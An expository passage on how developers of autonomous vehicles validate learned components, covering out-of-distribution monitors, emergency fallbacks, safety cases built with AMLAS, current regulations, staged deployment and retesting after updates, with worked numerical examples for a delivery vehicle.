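A detector that flagged all 100 unfamiliar images and no others would catch only 30 of the 129 errors, or 23 per cent, and the other 70 alarms would interrupt the model when its predictions were correct. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch.

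A monitor meant to prevent accidents is better judged by how well it detects the model's errors than by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. An alarm on an unfamiliar input that the model handled correctly still has some value for validation, because the test evidence may not cover that situation and the vehicle's success could be luck. Developers can record such inputs for later study and stop the vehicle only when there are signs that the model is wrong.

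### What the vehicle can do after an alarm

Lohn objects that detection is of limited use without a safe fallback. A driver-assistance system can hand control to the driver when it detects an unfamiliar input, but a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger must still decide for itself whether to swerve or hold its course. Lohn sees the same difficulty in military systems that have lost communications and in cyber defences that act too fast for a person to intervene.

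One response to unfamiliar conditions is the minimal-risk manoeuvre, a planned action that brings the vehicle to a reasonably safe state, usually a stop. How well this works depends on the vehicle's speed and location. Braking at 7 m/s², a delivery vehicle moving at 5 metres per second stops in about 2 metres. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second needs about 64 metres at the same braking rate, and a stationary car in a fast lane is itself a hazard. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but the car must first check that the shoulder is empty, perhaps using the same camera that triggered the alarm.

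False alarms make the quality of the fallback even more important. Take the detector from the base-rate example and treat each input as one encounter. Suppose the controller fails in 50 per cent of unfamiliar encounters and 0.1 per cent of familiar ones, and every alarm triggers a stop. The table gives failures as a percentage of all encounters:

| | No detector | Stops go wrong 1% of the time | Stops go wrong 5% of the time |
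|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar encounters | 0.050 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Familiar encounters | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.149 |
| Total | 0.150 | 0.112 | 0.156 |

The detector makes the vehicle less safe if more than about 4.4 per cent of stops go wrong, because more than nine in ten stops are responses to false alarms. Whether Lohn's objection holds therefore depends partly on the fallback's failure rate, and a developer who has not measured that rate can't know whether the detector helps.

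A vehicle with redundant sensors may be able to keep driving when one becomes unreliable. Lohn accepts that lidar or radar could take over from a camera system that is probably unreliable, but the vehicle then relies on fewer components, so its safety depends on how often this happens and how independent the sensors are. Darkness affects a camera but not lidar, while heavy snow can affect both. Ferreira and colleagues add that a backup sensor doesn't help with every unfamiliar condition. An overturned truck is as unusual in a lidar scan as in a photograph. A simple laser can detect that something is ahead but not whether it is a pedestrian or a moving car, and a vehicle that stopped for everything it detected would hardly be usable.

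Restricting the ODD reduces how often the vehicle needs a fallback. Lohn gives the example of keeping autonomous vehicles in sunny, dry places. A narrow ODD also makes it easier to detect when the vehicle has left it, since a clock and a rain sensor can replace a learned detector for those two limits. However, the restriction makes the vehicle less useful, and the fallback must still work in the rain because the vehicle will need it there.

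Researchers are also trying to generate fallbacks during operation. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, a 2025 system for mobile robots that uses large pretrained models to propose safe goals and then plans a path to one. It accepts new plans that are not close to a known failure. This filter is sensible, but it can't exclude kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

Lohn's objection is strongest when a hazard appears suddenly while the vehicle is moving fast. It is much weaker for a slow shift like nightfall on the runway, because an operator who gets the alert between runs can cancel the next one, and the vehicle needs no emergency manoeuvre.

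### Validating the detector

An OOD detector is usually a trained model and needs its own validation evidence. Hodge and colleagues ask for numerical requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, rather than a requirement for "a robust OOD detector". They also caution against relying on the area under the ROC curve, a popular score that averages performance over all thresholds. The vehicle will use only one threshold, and a low rate of missed cases matters more for a safety monitor than good average performance.

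Testers can estimate the false-alarm rate fairly easily from ordinary trips. Estimating the catch rate requires unfamiliar examples, and the result depends heavily on which ones they choose. A detector for street scenes may easily reject a photograph of a kitchen but miss a child in an unusual costume, and Hodge and colleagues list detecting such subtle differences as an open problem. If the detector catches 59 out of 59 independent examples of one condition, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 95 per cent of such cases, but the claim doesn't extend to other conditions. To estimate how the detector handles unexpected conditions, they can exclude some kinds of shift from its development and use them only in the final test.

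Hodge and colleagues point out that a detector built on a large pretrained model may look better in tests than it is, because the supposedly unfamiliar test images may have been in the model's training data. They also cite a study in which errors in the training labels clearly reduced the performance of 20 detection methods, in ways that were hard to predict.

A detector must also be fast. If it takes half a second, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres before it can respond. The worst-case running time matters most, but Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case.

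The developers then have to test the detector, controller and fallback together in a closed loop. They could cover the lens with mud, place an unfamiliar object in the road or dim the lights, and record whether the alarm came in time and the vehicle stopped safely. Repeating the trials with the detector switched off would show how many failures it prevents, and ordinary trips would show how many needless stops it causes. Retraining the controller can invalidate some of these results. For example, a Mahalanobis detector uses the network's own features, so retraining moves the feature clusters and the old threshold no longer applies.

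## From test results to a decision to deploy

The delivery vehicle's developers have audited their data, tested the controller under chosen shifts, and measured how often the monitor and the emergency stop fail. Someone still has to judge whether this evidence is enough to send the vehicle out alone. A safety case lets others challenge that judgement because it sets out each claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect them.

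### How engineers build a safety case

The author of a safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until a test result or a document can support each of them. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, adapted this method to trained models. Their process, developed at the University of York, has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and assign some of them to the trained component.
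2. **Requirements.** They turn these into properties they can measure on a model.
3. **Data.** They write down what the data must contain, collect the data and check them.
4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models and choose one with the help of internal test data.
5. **Verification.** Other people test the chosen model on data the developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, test the complete vehicle and plan for the model's errors.

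Each stage adds its own written argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a component that brakes for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of documentary evidence in the process.

Translating a system's requirements into measurable ones for its model depends heavily on judgement. Hawkins and colleagues start with a requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near it, in their correct positions. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. They also give the example of a requirement to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. A model could meet that requirement even if most of the people it missed were children, so a developer who copied the figure would also need to set a minimum for each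 group.

The verification stage is meant to prevent developers from fitting the model to its final test. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and to keep the resulting data secret from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass those particular images without fixing the wider weakness.

AMLAS covers only the trained component. It assumes that the vehicle's safety requirements are correct, which the wider safety case must show. It also focuses on models that developers train on labelled examples before release, so it suits the delivery vehicle's detector better than a planner that learns by trial and error.

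### An argument for the delivery vehicle

Suppose the developers want to claim that the vehicle will pass too close to a person on no more than 0.1 per cent of its trips. The claim covers the town's streets at any hour, in dry weather or light rain. With invented figures, their argument might run as follows:

| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | If the detector finds a pedestrian at 10 metres, the vehicle can stop in time | Braking trials and hazard analysis |
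| Data | The data contain enough examples of every listed condition | Counts for each condition and checks on the labels |
| Model | The detector meets its target in each listed condition | Results on the secret verification data, and shift tests |
| Vehicle | With its monitor on, the vehicle fails on 0.05 per cent of trips in the listed conditions | Closed-loop tests, weighted by each condition's share of trips |
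| Match to the town | The listed conditions and their shares describe the trips the vehicle will make | A review of sample trips, and judgement |
| Operation | In an unlisted condition, the monitor raises an alarm and the vehicle stops safely | Tests with kinds of shift that the monitor's developers did not use |

The requirement has some margin. At 5 metres per second, a vehicle that takes half a second to react travels 2.5 metres before it brakes and 1.8 metres while braking at 7 m/s², so it stops after 4.3 metres. If snow limited braking to 2 m/s², the vehicle would need about 8.8 metres to stop, which is still less than 10.

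An unmeasured shift would make the argument fail at the step that matches the results to the town. Suppose the operator starts a late-evening service and the share of trips on unlit lanes doubles. The data counts, the detector's results and the failure rate for each condition would still be correct, but the 0.05 per cent would be wrong because it depends on the old share of trips in each condition. The developers can guard against this by checking these shares every month.

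Conditions missing from the list are harder to deal with. Suppose that, as in the earlier review of 10,000 trips, the developers estimate that 0.4 per cent of trips will meet one. If $s$ is the failure rate on those trips, the top claim requires

$$0.996 \times 0.0005 + 0.004 \times s \le 0.001$$

so $s$ can be at most about 12.5 per cent. Assume that the controller would fail on every such trip unless the monitor intervened, and that 1 per cent of stops go wrong. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of the unlisted conditions, $s$ is 10.9 per cent and the claim holds. If it catches 85 per cent, $s$ is 15.9 per cent, the overall failure rate is about 0.11 per cent, and the claim is false.

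The decision therefore depends on a difference of five percentage points in how well the monitor detects conditions that nobody has listed. The developers have estimated this detection rate from their tests, but the National Academies point out that such an estimate is valid only if the unfamiliar examples in the test are representative of those the system will encounter later, and that nobody can check this before deployment. The safety case should state that the 90 per cent was measured on the chosen examples and that applying it to the town is a judgement.

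Hawkins and colleagues require developers to monitor such assumptions in service and to plan for their failure. In their example, a car's pedestrian detector works only in daylight, so the car returns control to a human driver when the light fades. The delivery vehicle has no driver, so its developers need to make it stop safely instead. The 2021 guidance gives less detail on how to show that a system stays safe in operation than on how to test a model, and refers readers elsewhere for much of the argument about operational safety.

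### What current rules ask for

A rule can require a measurement, with a number to compare against a limit, or a justification, which an assessor reads and accepts or rejects. Current rules use both, but they mostly ask for justification when it comes to whether data are representative:

| Rule or guidance | Representative data | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Measure coverage against written requirements, and justify any gaps | Monitor assumptions, and repeat the deployment stage for each update |
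| UN rules on automated driving | Justify in the safety case | Test in several settings, then monitor and report in service |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Justify that the data are sufficiently representative | Measure and declare accuracy, and justify robustness |
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Justify the choice of scenarios | Measure the remaining risk against the maker's own target |

Even AMLAS, the most specific of these about data, allows gaps in the data. In one of its examples, 43 road signs combine with different times of day, weather and degrees of obstruction to give 16,856 cases. Developers don't have to have data for every case, but they should identify the cases without data and explain why those gaps do not matter.

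UN vehicle rules include both approaches. An older regulation on automated lane keeping requires a vehicle to pass set scenarios, which the National Academies compare to a driving test. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the co-chair of the drafting group told a March 2026 meeting that the new rules for fully automated driving rely more on safety management, the safety case, and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

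The proposed rules still require manufacturers to run virtual, track and real-world tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A proposed amendment of 10 June, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The standard is qualitative, however. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the January draft required a system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This wording does not specify a miss rate, so an assessor has to decide what it means for a child on an unlit lane. In the spring, officials were still drafting guidance on how to interpret the rules, with a revision due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

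The rules are not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) states that the Secretary-General received the draft regulation on 28 July 2026 and that it will count as adopted unless countries block it within six months. The regulation falls under a 1958 agreement that, The Korea Herald reports, lets countries sell one another's approved vehicles without further controls. An approval could therefore be valid in places the test evidence does not cover. A vehicle approved on tests from dry southern roads could go on sale in a country with long winters, so either the ODD in its safety case must be specific enough to exclude those winters or the tests must include them. The United States, China and Canada voted for the same rules under a separate agreement without mutual recognition. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA,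 the international motoring federation, calls the regulations a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also consider the place and setting of use. The article sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but sets no general pass mark, and developers must declare their accuracy measurements in the instructions. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Neither article applies directly to cars that need EU type approval, because the Act leaves these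 to vehicle law.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun. The standard has manufacturers search for hazardous scenarios, including ones they did not know about, and compare the remaining risk with a target that they set and justify. This involves measuring the risk, but a weak target would be easy to meet.

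Aviation regulators have moved cautiously. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the first usable guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). That guidance covered only systems that assist a person, so it did not apply to learned controllers.

Regulators have good reasons to prefer justifications to fixed requirements. A requirement for 500 night images, for example, would be too low for a city and unnecessary for a vehicle that works only by day, and developers could meet it with 500 images from one street. But an assessor can accept a poor justification, especially when the manufacturer knows far more about the system. The timing of a review also matters, because if a reviewer notices only at the end of a project that winter nights are missing from the data, fixing the gap would take another winter of recording. The National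 Academies note that the US aviation regulator usually becomes involved early in development, while the road regulator more often does so near the end.

### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

The National Academies trace many of these difficulties to a gap between two professions. Machine-learning researchers usually start with an existing dataset and try to improve average accuracy, while safety engineers start with what could go wrong and work out what evidence they need. The National Academies conclude that combining the two approaches will require a new engineering discipline. They also find that current trained components do not meet the standards for safety-critical work, because the statistical assumptions behind them discount rare events.

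They propose instead to divide the ODD into scenarios and set a separate accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors would do more harm. Developers would then collect the data each scenario needs, and a separate team would write its own data requirements for verification. The National Academies suggest having several teams write requirements independently, and treat agreement between the teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid.

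The teams could also compare their lists to estimate how many hazardous scenarios they have all missed. Suppose one team lists 60 scenarios and another lists 50, with 40 on both lists. The second team found 40 of the first team's 60, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all hazardous scenarios, there are $50 / (2/3) = 75$ of them. The two lists together contain 70, which leaves about five that neither team found. This estimate is probably too low, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

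The National Academies report a similar imbalance in research on evaluation. Most of it measures how well a learning method performs on a task, while methods for evaluating a complete system in its real setting hardly exist. Work on how systems recover from unexpected conditions is especially scarce. These findings are an expert committee's judgement, not the result of a survey or experiment, but they agree with the robot and driving studies in earlier sections, where models with similar scores behaved very differently in use.

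The committee also wants developers to keep extending a system after it enters service by detecting new kinds of object, collecting examples of them and retraining the model. This addresses the conditions missing from the delivery vehicle's list, but it also means the operator will repeatedly replace a tested model with an untested one.

### Releasing in stages

Since nobody can fully check the match to the town in advance, the operator can release the vehicle in stages that limit how much harm a wrong assumption can do:

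1. A person drives while the controller runs in the background, and the developers compare its decisions with the driver's.
2. Five vehicles deliver by day in dry weather, each with an attendant who can stop it.
3. The same five work without attendants.
4. The operator adds lit streets at night, then light rain, then unlit lanes, each time starting with attendants.
5. The operator adds more vehicles.

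Hawkins and colleagues call the background run a shadow deployment. It tests the controller on real streets at little risk but, like any open-loop test, cannot show what the controller's mistakes would have led to.

The operator needs a criterion for each step before the step begins. By the $3/n$ rule, a failure-rate limit of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 independent trips without a failure. Five vehicles that each make 20 trips a day would complete these in a month. Even a vehicle with a true failure rate of 0.02 per cent, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trips without a failure. The operator could instead plan a longer step that allows a stated number of failures.

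Restarting the count after each failure would undermine the test. A vehicle that fails on exactly 0.1 per cent of trips has a 5 per cent chance of passing on its first attempt, but if the operator keeps restarting the count, the vehicle will eventually complete 3,000 trips in a row without failing. On average this takes about 19,000 trips, including 19 failures. The operator should start again only after changing something that plausibly caused the failure, and should keep the earlier failures on record.

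The criterion has to specify conditions as well as a number of trips, because a month of trips in June includes no frost and few hours of darkness. It could require at least 30 separate nights, ten of them below freezing. If an attendant stops the vehicle before it reaches a cyclist, the log will record the trip as safe. The developers therefore have to replay the encounter in a simulator, estimate what the vehicle would have done, and count the trip as a failure if it would have passed too close.

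Near misses are more common than injuries, so they provide evidence sooner. The National Academies want operators to report crashes and near misses to an independent body, which would analyse the causes and publish the results. They also want a process that forces operators to upgrade vehicles already in service. The operator also needs criteria for restricting the service, such as an automatic return to daylight-only operation after two failures in the dark, and these are easier to agree on before anyone has lost money by following them.

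### What to test again after a change

AMLAS requires developers to go through its deployment stage for every update, and to return to earlier stages when new findings make this necessary. Most safety standards already require new tests and recertification after a change. The National Academies say these requirements will have to expand for trained components, and warn that a small change to the data, the model or its surroundings can have a very large effect on behaviour.

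Repeating every test after every change would be slow, so developers have to work out which evidence still applies. For the delivery vehicle, the division might be:

| Change | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the detector with more night images | Braking trials, and the shares of conditions in the town | The detector's results in all conditions, including daytime, the monitor's threshold, and closed-loop tests |
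| A second town, with the same software | Failure rates in conditions that are the same in both towns | The list of conditions and their shares, traffic rules, and the monitor's false-alarm rate |
| A new camera | The shares of conditions, and braking trials | Whether the old images are still relevant, and nearly all results for the detector and vehicle |
| A new written rule in the planner | The detector's results on recorded images | Closed-loop tests, because the vehicle will reach different positions |

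Daytime tests are still needed after retraining on night images, because a retrained model can lose abilities that nobody meant to change, even when its total number of failures falls. Suppose the old detector failed 30 of 10,000 test encounters and the new one fails 25. If the new version fixed 20 of the old failures, it must have introduced 15 new ones. The developers should examine those 15 before release. If eight of them involve wheelchair users, the lower total does not justify deployment. The school-bus defect that Waymo attributed to particular software releases in 2025 would have been a failure of this kind.

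The verification data also become a less reliable test as the developers learn which encounters the model failed, so the verification team should replace some of the data after each release. The National Academies similarly propose that experts regularly change and randomise the scenarios in public safety tests so that manufacturers cannot design for them.

Waymo withdrew from freeways in 2026 after the construction-zone incidents, a documented example of narrowing an ODD and then having to revalidate. The withdrawal removed the hazard before the software update was ready. Evidence from city streets still applied to driving on those streets because the software had not yet changed.

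Before the updated robotaxi returns to freeways, it needs to avoid construction zones in tests with many layouts of signs, cones and lane markings, including some that the developers did not use when preparing the update. It also has to drive normally where there is no construction, because braking for a stray cone at freeway speed would create a new hazard. If the same software runs on city streets, its performance there needs checking too. Confirming the repair through ordinary driving would be slow, because the known incidents were so rare that a few weeks without one would be weak evidence.

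### Should developers wait for more evidence?

People who favour early release argue that delay also leads to deaths. If a fleet would replace a billion miles of human driving a year, then at the RAND report's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that driving would result in about 10.9 deaths a year. A fleet 10 per cent safer would prevent about 1.1 of them each year, so waiting five years for stronger evidence would mean five or six deaths that the fleet would have prevented.

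This assumes that the fleet is safer, which is what the evidence is supposed to establish. If it were 20 per cent more dangerous, releasing it would cause about 2.2 extra deaths a year. If these were the only two possibilities, early release would save lives on average only if the fleet had more than a two-thirds chance of being safer. RAND estimates that showing a 20 per cent improvement from death counts takes about 11 billion miles, or 11 years for this fleet.

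Vehicles in service reveal some faults that no test would have found, so later versions improve faster. Supporters of early release can cite this in its defence, but the argument is weaker for foreseeable hazards such as flooded roads and construction zones.

The National Academies' committee, by contrast, wants regulators to stop relying on investigations after accidents, and manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use. It compares this to medical research, in which a review board must approve an experiment on people before it begins and then continues to check it. Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, who have at least chosen to ride in it, pedestrians have not agreed to take part in a test. Deaths could also fall on average but rise for some people, such as children, whom pedestrian detectors miss more often.

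Learned controllers also differ from human drivers in that one faulty update can make every vehicle in a fleet misclassify a new road sign on the same day, whereas a driver who misunderstands the sign endangers only the people nearby. The International Energy Agency, cited in The Korea Herald, forecasts between 700,000 and three million robotaxis by 2035. A defect shared by all of them would reach roughly 90 to 375 times as many vehicles as in 2025.

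Releasing vehicles in stages makes the decision less all-or-nothing. A trial of 10 million miles would involve about 0.11 deaths at the human rate and 0.13 if the vehicles were 20 per cent more dangerous, so a wrong guess about their safety would do little harm on average. Such a trial could reveal common failures but would provide almost no evidence about the death rate, so the harder decision comes later, when the operator wants to go from hundreds of vehicles to hundreds of thousands.

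The losses from waiting also depend on what the system replaces. A robotaxi that replaces a tired driver at night might save lives. The delivery vehicle would save some lives if it replaced a speeding van, but few if it replaced a courier on foot. If the developers have no recordings from unlit lanes and keep the vehicle off them for one more winter, the operator would mainly lose some evening deliveries.
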